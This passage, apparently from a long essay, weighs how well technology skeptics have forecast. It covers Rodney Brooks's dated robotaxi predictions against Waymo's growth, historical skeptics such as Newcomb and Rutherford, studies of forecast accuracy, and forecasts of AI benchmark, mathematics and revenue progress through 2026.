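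Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But its third-quarter rides were 3% below the previous quarter's, partly because it stopped using freeways from May until the end of July after several safety incidents. Its cars drove nearly half of their third-quarter miles without a passenger, and Waymo earns nothing from those miles.

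Amazon's Zoox runs vehicles with no steering wheel in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the San Francisco service was "still not really available to the public".

Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front seat. Musk said in October that Tesla would have 500 cars there by the end of the year, but by November he was talking of doubling the fleet. According to Brooks, Tesla's taxis still had a person on board or in a car right behind them in July 2026. Brooks is not a neutral source, since he has mocked Musk's forecasts for years.

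In 2023 a car from the now-defunct robotaxi company Cruise dragged a person whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote in January 2024 that skeptics had been "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. That verdict was premature, because Waymo's robotaxis kept running.

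### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a table of predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He labels them NET (no earlier than a given year), BY (by a given year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050). He said his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations.

| Brooks's 2018 entry | Date | Result by December 2026 |
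|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Right |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Right: Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Open, but probably right |
| Driverless taxis with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" in a major US city | NET 2032 | Wrong or nearly wrong |
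| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Right, but nobody seems to be working on one |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | Open, and the second date looks bad |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Right: they were below 8.5% in 2025 |

The first entry reads NET 2022 in the original and in the 2020 and 2021 reviews, but NET 2021 from the 2023 review onward, although Brooks says he has never changed those columns. He was right with either date, and the original was almost exact.

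Brooks has already marked his 50-city prediction as correct, because Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He assumed it would finish 2026 with ten cities, but it had 14 by September. The target is also easier to reach than he suggests, because his wording refers to the 100 biggest cities, which include suburbs. Brooks once noted that Chandler, outside Phoenix, ranks 84th. Counted that way, Waymo is probably in well over 14 of the 100, but still far from 50.

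In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well overall but were "a little too optimistic". His date labels can't really support this judgment. An entry marked "no earlier than" (NET) 2021 is wrong only if the event happens before 2021, and it stays right if the event never happens. Only one entry about cars also has a deadline (a BY date), so only that entry could be proved wrong by a delay. Brooks can call his predictions too optimistic only by treating the NET dates as his best guesses.

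Read as best guesses, his predictions had mixed accuracy. He was too optimistic about electric cars and about the changes he thought driverless cars would need or bring, such as special lanes and cities without human drivers. His dates for the first taxi services were about right. His date for the service most people wanted, a driverless car that comes when they call it and takes them where they want to go, was about eight years too late.

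### Does a car with remote help count as driverless?

Brooks accepts that Waymo has offered something that "looks and feels like" that service in San Francisco since about 2024, but he does not count it because people help the cars remotely. When a Waymo gets stuck, a worker in an operations center can look through its cameras and tell it, for example, to turn left instead of right. Other staff talk to passengers, and gig workers earn around $20 for jobs like shutting a door left open. In 2025 Brooks created a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have arrived but depend on people the companies rarely mention.

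A reader called bhelkey accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" in an online discussion that calvinfo posted as *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. The accusation has some merit, because the original 2018 post does not mention remote help. But Brooks had already ruled out remote operation in January 2019, when he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". In 2021 he told reporters to ask whether a remote worker could even set a point for the car to drive to. This was also a normal use of the term. Kalra and Paddock, summarizing the engineering standard, write that highly automated vehicles drive themselves in certain conditions without needing a person to intervene.

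But Brooks has not applied the rule consistently. In January 2023 he described his Cruise rides as "a truly driverless taxi service". A year later, after Cruise admitted that people had been intervening a few percent of the time, he wrote that no such service had existed. In July 2026 he decided to count services with remote help toward the 50-city entry, which did not affect his score. He left open the NET 2032 entry, where the same decision would have done much to prove him wrong.

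The two sides also disagree about how often the cars need help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the rate was "believed to be every few miles". Bhelkey answered that Waymo had driven about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in 2024, but California's disengagement reports cover test cars in which a safety driver takes over, so they don't measure remote help. Using the regulator's newer data, which do measure it, Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles and about four for every hundred rides. If "every few miles" means every four, Brooks overstated Waymo's rate by a factor of about fifty, and bhelkey understated it by a similar factor. The true rate may be somewhat higher than Hubbard's if workers also help cars that have not stopped.

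Brooks's better argument is that remote staff reduce the savings from not paying a driver, which were supposed to make driverless taxis cheap. Judging by the new figures, the reduction is small. If each stop took five minutes of a worker's time and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, Waymo would need about one hour of remote help for every 165 hours of driving. That leaves out cleaners, gig workers and the extra staff it would need on hand for the next power cut. Still, a company that employs one remote helper for dozens of cars has removed most of the driving labor.

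I would mark the 2032 entry wrong on "driverless". Brooks has two other defenses in his original wording. The first is the word "arbitrary", since Waymo still chooses where to pick him up and often drops him some distance from his house. The second is his requirement of a viable business. Waymo was taking in about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, but that doesn't show it was making a profit. His critics would have had less to complain about if he had relied on these two points from the beginning.

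### Two different doubts

Cringely, Lee and Brooks were right to doubt the forecast dates around 2020. Investors who listened to them could have avoided some expensive mistakes. In December 2020, Uber gave away its self-driving division along with $400 million in cash.

By the end of 2024, Waymo was carrying passengers in three large cities, so anyone who had concluded from those failures that driverless taxis were still decades away was soon proved wrong. Brooks never predicted that the taxis themselves were decades away, but he came close in January 2023, when he wrote that Cruise was "decades away from profitability". Cruise closed before that prediction could be tested.

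Urmson avoided the mistake by giving separate dates for the first fleets and for cars everywhere. Brooks draws a similar distinction in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid demonstrations, while hype can appear within months. Large-scale deployment often takes another twenty years or more, and changing a whole economy takes over fifty. He thinks people go wrong when they see progress at one speed and expect it at another. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake in all of his examples, but he gave no evidence that the pace could not change.

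Waymo's growth allows a rough check of his claim about deployment. The United States has about 260 million cars. If Waymo's fleet of 3,600 kept doubling every year, it would reach that number in about sixteen years. A taxi can serve many more people than a private car, and if each one replaced ten cars, thirteen years would be enough. Few companies that build physical things keep doubling for that long, and Denver is the only city with regular heavy snow where Waymo has opened.

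## Skeptics who were wrong, and what large collections of forecasts show

Brooks predicted that one kind of driverless taxi would arrive about eight years later than it did. Other skeptics have done much worse, and a few were proved wrong within weeks. In three famous cases, from aviation, nuclear physics and neural networks, the skeptics knew a great deal, and much of what they said about the methods of their day was correct.

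### Newcomb and the flying machine

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb explained why he did not expect people to fly. If a flying machine is doubled in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square meter of wing has to hold up twice the weight. Newcomb added that the larger machine's engine would have less than eight times the power. He concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. A machine that could carry a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

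Newcomb's geometry is right, but he left out speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support its extra weight by flying 1.41 times as fast. It then needs 11.3 times the power for eight times the weight, or 41% more power per kilogram, which is a real but modest handicap. In 1896 Samuel Langley flew a steam-powered model weighing more than 10 kilograms for over half a mile. By the same rule, scaling that model up to thirty times its weight, about that of the Wright brothers' aircraft with its pilot, would require only about 1.8 times as much power per kilogram.

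Engines were improving enough to make up such a difference. Newcomb reasoned about steam, but gasoline motors had been getting lighter and more efficient, according to the glider pioneer Octave Chanute, quoted in Today in Science History.

Newcomb made a similar mistake about wings. He wanted a metal sheet twenty meters square and a millimeter thick that would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminum sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tons, but it is far too floppy. The Wrights made their wings stiff by stretching cloth over wooden frames and bracing one wing against another with wires. Newcomb also thought a flying machine would drop to the ground if its engine failed, although people had been flying gliders for years.

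In October 1903, after Langley's full-sized machine had failed, Newcomb suggested in an article that flight might be like squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible, though he added that past experience did not force this conclusion. Today in Science History dates the article to 22 October, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. Elsewhere he was more confident. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his claim to have a complete demonstration that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" would let people fly long distances. The demonstration covered only what was already known, and he had not considered a machine like the Wrights'.

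### Rutherford and the chain reaction

At a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion about turning one element into another. He said that anyone who expected to get power this way was talking "moonshine". Physicists at the time were firing protons at nuclei. A hit could release more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

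Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the talk the next day and thought of a way around the problem while walking through London. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a neutron sets off a reaction that releases two more neutrons, and each of those sets off another reaction, the number doubles at every step, and the experimenter has to supply only the first neutron. After eighty doublings there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, or about one for every nucleus in half a kilogram of uranium.

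Rutherford was right about proton beams, but he wrongly treated them as the only way to get energy out of nuclei. *Atomic Transmutation*, an account of the Leicester meeting, points out that physics had changed almost completely since 1907, when Rutherford opened a similar session on the structure of the atom. He had made some of the most important discoveries of those years himself, so he had good reason to expect more discoveries.

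Szilard did not yet know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin found at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and physicists produced the first working chain reaction on 2 December 1942, as the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* recounts. The first nuclear power station to supply a grid opened in 1954. Someone who said in 1933 that atomic power stations were at least twenty years away would have been right, even though Szilard had the essential idea a day after Rutherford's speech.

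### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the 1960s Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons were the best-known neural networks. The simplest kind has a single layer, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights. In *Perceptrons* (1969) Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks cannot solve certain problems, however long they are trained.

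The smallest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), in which the network should answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The network has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer is "no", so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first on, the answer is "yes", so *a* > *t*.
- With only the second on, the answer is "yes", so *b* > *t*.
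- With both on, the answer is "no", so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

The two middle conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

A second layer removes the difficulty. One unit can detect that at least one input is on (weights of 1, threshold 0.5), and another can detect that both are on (weights of 1, threshold 1.5). A final unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and gives "yes" if the result is more than 0.5. In 1969 researchers could set such weights by hand but had no good general method for a network to learn them. Unlike their theorems, Minsky and Papert's suspicion that extending perceptrons would be "sterile" was a guess. In 1968 Papert had criticized Dreyfus for treating his own failure to think of a method as evidence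 that none existed, and the guess about extensions has the same weakness.

Many readers concluded that the authors had proved neural networks in general to be a dead end. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who studied the controversy, argues that this reading became official because symbolic AI was becoming established. Its supporters were gaining control of funding and positions, and the reading justified their choices. Researchers close to the subject could still interpret the results in several ways, so Olazaran's account makes it hard to blame the theorems for the lost years. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people also rewrote the history of the debate.

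This time the doubters were in the majority, and the optimists were the minority of researchers who kept working on neural networks. Someone who always sides with the minority, or always with the skeptics, would be right in some of these cases and wrong in others.

### The official forecast for solar power

In solar energy, too, the established forecast was the slow one. In the main scenario of the 2018 *World Energy Outlook*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, annual additions of solar capacity kept falling, to about 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2020 the world added about 135 gigawatts, according to IEA figures reported in PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021).

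The IEA made this mistake repeatedly. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's successive projections with actual installations. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly constant. If installations actually grow by 25% a year, a flat projection is too low by a factor of three after five years. Raising the starting point corrects last year's error, but the new five-year projection will be too low by the same factor.

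*IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (pv magazine, 2025) reports that since 1993 even the IEA's most progressive scenarios had been far too low. Policy changes may explain part of the gap, because the IEA's main scenario shows what would follow from policies governments have adopted or announced, and so is not strictly a forecast, and governments did later do more for solar power. But if policy changes were the only reason, at least the scenarios with ambitious policies should have come closer.

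The IEA eventually changed some of its assumptions. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* describes a major revision in 2020 to the assumed cost of financing wind and solar projects, and another 25% increase in the near-term growth forecast in 2021.

### When the means change

All of these forecasts assumed that the available technology and methods would stay roughly the same. Newcomb assumed steam engines and solid metal wings, and Rutherford assumed proton beams. Many readers of *Perceptrons* thought only of single-layer networks. The IEA's projections failed even without a new invention, because manufacturers kept making solar panels cheaper and in larger numbers.

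Skeptics who turned out to be right often reasoned in the same way, by finding fault with a particular method. Lidsky argued against fusion reactors that burn deuterium and tritium, and Dreyfus was right about programs made of hand-written rules. Such arguments can show that one method will probably fail, but to get a timeline, a skeptic also has to estimate how long people will take to find and develop another.

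Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds a better method. The chance that nobody has found one is 90% after two years, 60% after ten and 36% after twenty. The same argument about today's methods could therefore justify confidence that a technology won't arrive within two years, but not that it won't arrive within twenty. Development time strengthens the skeptic's position, as the 21 years between Rutherford's speech and the first nuclear power station show. It helped Newcomb much less, because several inventors were already building aircraft in 1901.

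Newcomb also made a good argument that people rarely quote. He observed that a wise person in 1801, asked to imagine the coming century, would probably have predicted flying machines but not railways, steamships or the telegraph. Past inventions are therefore weak evidence that inventors will produce the particular one people have long wanted. He made a better forecast than his notorious one when he said he expected the twentieth century to bring things even more surprising than the airship.

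### Four collections of forecasts

These cases are famous because the doubters were wrong, so larger collections of forecasts might be a better guide to how often doubters are wrong. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examines 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) uses a collection of forecasts compiled for the US Defense Department. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) follows up that work with forecasts made at least ten years ahead, about population and the economy as well as technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines what writers in the 1990s expected armies to have by about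 2020.

| Study | Sample | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 forecasts from 1967 | Eight judges gave an average of 2 or better on a five-point scale | About 45% right |
| Fye and colleagues | About 310 forecasts | The event happened close to the predicted year, within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% right up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 documents | The same 30% rule | 35% right |
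| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts from five sources | Ten US Army scientists judged whether the technology existed, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 |

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) is the source for the size of Fye's sample. It also reports that experts were best at predicting which events would happen, while forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate about timing.

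Much of the difference between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the forecasts were graded. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain weapon in 2020, and armies had it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, because they accepted any date up to 2020. Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong, because they allowed an error of only 30% of the 25 years, or seven and a half years either way. Kott and Perconti also accepted a tested prototype anywhere in the world, which is a much easier criterion than widespread use.

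Kahn and Wiener's list is the clearest case of overconfidence. Muehlhauser (2016) concludes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to arrive by 2000. If they gave each one a 90% chance and 45% arrived, their average Brier score is 0.45. Giving each one a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and lower scores are better. Albright's judges gave high marks to the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere, and some of the lowest to the forecast of human hibernation lasting months.

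Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap, with an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Albright's explanation is that computing already had steady trends in performance and cost by 1967. This suggests that skeptics are more likely to be wrong where such a trend exists, as it did for solar panels. Early AI is a partial exception, because computers improved quickly but Simon's ten-year forecasts still failed.

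Mullins found that 37% of forecasts more than twenty years ahead were right, about the same as the 34% of ten-year forecasts. But the 30% rule allows three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one. She calculated that a random guess would be right 12% of the time at ten years and 23% to 38% of the time at 21 to 36 years. The ten-year forecasts were therefore much better than guessing, but the longest ones may have been hardly better.

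She also concluded that every forecasting method beat a random guess, but expert opinion was right only 17% of the time, below her figure of 21% for random guessing. Her test did not show that the experts were worse than guessing, but that does not mean they were better. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

### Too early or too late?

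Albright, like Kott and Perconti, counted a technology's early arrival as a success. Their results can therefore identify forecasts that were too early, because the technology had not arrived by the deadline, but not forecasts that were too late. Fye and colleagues counted large errors in either direction as failures, so their success rates do not show which direction was more common.

Mullins compared predicted and actual dates and concluded that forecasts were equally likely to be early or late. For most methods, the average error was less than a year and a half. But the events that experts predicted happened about six years earlier than they had said, so the experts appear to have been too cautious.

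But she could calculate an error only for events that had happened and could be dated. Of the 423 forecasts in her main analysis, 187 had no such date. Some of these predicted a condition, such as a stable population share, that failed to hold, so they couldn't be classed as early or late. Many of the others described developments that had still not occurred, and including them would shift the balance toward "too early". Among the expert forecasts, only 19 of 58 events had a date. Some of these forecasts may also have looked late because the graders misunderstood them. For example, one said that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942.

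Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala faced a harder version of this problem when they collected dated predictions of human-level AI. Because the technology had not arrived, they could identify predictions that were too early but none that were too late. Until it arrives, a collection like theirs will make enthusiasts look worse than skeptics, whichever group is closer to the truth.

### Why the collections cannot settle the question

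In 2018 the Open Philanthropy Project paid for Mullins's study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019) wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that the study's results, like those of the earlier studies, were difficult to learn from. One reason is vague wording. A 1964 forecast had "reliable weather forecasts" in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Another predicted "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or many ordinary ones.

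Few of the forecasters stated probabilities, unlike those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between experts and superforecasters. Without probabilities, graders have to treat "likely" and "certain" alike. Mullins's rules counted a stated probability of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen, and 40% or less as a prediction that it would not. A skeptic who gave a technology a 35% chance would have been graded wrong if it arrived. Kott and Perconti went further and removed caveats. If a writer said that a weapon was possible provided research went well, the two recorded a prediction that it would exist.

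That was harsh on the forecasters, but other parts of the grading were generous. On one measure, a forecast was correct if it pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still attracting investment, and 89% of the forecasts passed. Fusion forecasts from the 1950s would pass too. The assessors also worked for the US Army, which develops many of these technologies. Kott and Perconti thought a more serious limitation was that they had not counted technologies that arrived but that no one in their sample had predicted.

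These collections contain very few forecasts by skeptics, which is the biggest problem with using them to judge skeptics. Mullins reports that her dataset of 441 forecasts includes none that something would not happen before a certain date. Kott and Perconti's list of 81 has about five doubtful forecasts, all from one book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He expected, for example, that armies would not have laser weapons on vehicles or aircraft, and that their networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti do not score these forecasts separately. Kahn and Wiener also listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, but Albright graded only the 100 innovations they thought likely.

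Two older samples come closer to testing skeptical predictions directly. Kott and Perconti describe a study of mental health care in which forecasters in 1981 predicted that nine developments would occur within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18, but that total does not show whether the negative predictions were more accurate than the positive ones.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists did no better in their own fields than other people. Predictions of change and predictions of no change did not differ significantly in accuracy. This last result is the most direct evidence about skeptics in any of these collections, although someone who predicts no change may never have heard of the invention a timeline skeptic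 doubts.

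## Doubts about AI progress since 2022, checked against results

Many forecasts about AI since 2022 state probabilities, unlike most of the older forecasts, and more of them come from doubters. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They finished in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

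Four of these questions were about what AI would be able to do. Three of them covered benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on AI models: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the Olympiad gold medal. AI did better on all four than either group thought likely.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
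|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters, who were the skeptics here, did badly. If these are treated as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Even Christiano, the more skeptical party in the Olympiad bet, had given the gold medal an 8% chance a year earlier.

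If the four outcomes are treated as independent, the experts gave this combination about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But better language models led to all four, so they were not independent, and it is safer to count them as one large surprise.

The more skeptical group of forecasters was less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

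Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change makes a skeptic look good on most subjects, but it would have failed on the AI benchmarks.

The institute also found no clear link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks, including human extinction. The superforecasters' misses on AI therefore don't show who is right about the more distant questions. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.

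### Benchmarks

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had raised their expectations. The website AI Digest asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses.

| Benchmark | Best score around the end of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
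| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 looks almost perfect, but many respondents made their forecasts after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast made before the announcement was lower than 24%, so o3 had already exceeded it before 2025 began.

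Epoch AI also compared respondents by timeline. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half of all respondents expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so most of the later group still expected it before 2047, the median forecast among researchers surveyed in 2023. The result is therefore weak evidence about people more skeptical than this group.

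The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, greatly underestimated AI progress on programming contests. Their median forecast for the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

Todd, who sits on the panel, was more optimistic than most of its members but still underestimated progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons. After progress sped up in 2024, he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. On the scale he thinks appropriate, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from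 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a two-point gain and predicts another two points will quickly fall behind.

Some forecasts overestimated progress. The SWE-bench forecast in the table was too high, and one commentator expected a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. In AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, the grader judged that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the surveyed researchers expected, and game playing more slowly.

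### Mathematics

Doubters, like nearly everyone else, were most wrong about AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054.

AI researchers apparently thought original mathematics was a different kind of problem, and they expected faster progress on some other tasks. In a survey a year earlier, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers together gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or produce a song that passed for a popular musician's.

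The LEAP experts came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 277 of them between 18 August and 15 September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The median for 2030 was 20%, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the upper and lower quartiles for 2040 at 81% and 30%.

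AI solved one within a year of the survey. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the fluid starts out moving smoothly. They can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the 166-page solution cost at least $15 million in computing and built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It still counts for the LEAP question, which also included substantial help from AI. The experts were badly surprised too, since their 20%, spread evenly up to the end of 2030, comes to about 4% a year.

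In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the forecast from the website Metaculus, which was 2035 a week earlier and in the 2040s as recently as July. He warns that many forecasters there do not keep their numbers current, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

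Forecasters may have overreacted to the Riemann proof. Within a week of it, the implied chance on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the new price an overreaction.

One failed forecast came closer than most of the cautious ones. Aidan McLau, an AI commentator, had given a 60% chance that a model from OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks him wrong, but he missed the date by about nine months, compared with 28 years for the median researcher. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

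### Revenue and the wider economy

Even enthusiasts underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median AI Digest respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

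Revenue forecasts were wrong again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined revenue by the end of the year, and that they passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by the AI Futures Project, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

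Skeptics were more accurate about the economy as a whole, though theirs was not a minority view. Todd says most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. This result also fits the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which puts transformative economic effects decades away. In late 2025 people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks, slightly more than the 4% most panelists had expected, so AI can spread faster than forecast without much change in economic output or employment.

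Some of this division appeared in an earlier tournament that Open Philanthropy analyzed. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but slightly overestimated economic indicators, though the second error was small enough to be chance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI largely agrees but says revenue may be an exception, since customers do not usually pay that much for products that are not useful.

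### Dates that executives missed

The people who expected AGI by 2025 were wrong. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". As that date approached, he said superintelligence would come in 2025 or else "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026. Doubters were right to reject Musk's first date, but nearly everyone else rejected it too. Even among the AI Digest respondents, about half expected human-level AI after 2030.

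In early 2025 Amodei made a narrower forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. A reader could reasonably have taken Amodei to mean lines of code, so this verdict too depends on what counts as the forecast coming true. The AI Forecast Ledger also marks Amodei's forecast as missed, along with one by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

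Todd judges the company leaders more kindly, since what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. That error is small compared with the carmakers' errors on driverless cars, but it would matter much more if longer forecasts slipped by the same factor. In January 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would surpass almost everyone by the end of 2027, and tripling that wait moves the date to the start of 2034. Nobody yet knows whether the error grows in proportion to the length of the forecast.

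Todd also has a stake in this judgment. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. Still, he published his own failures alongside everyone else's, and others can check the numbers for the forecasts he scored in detail.

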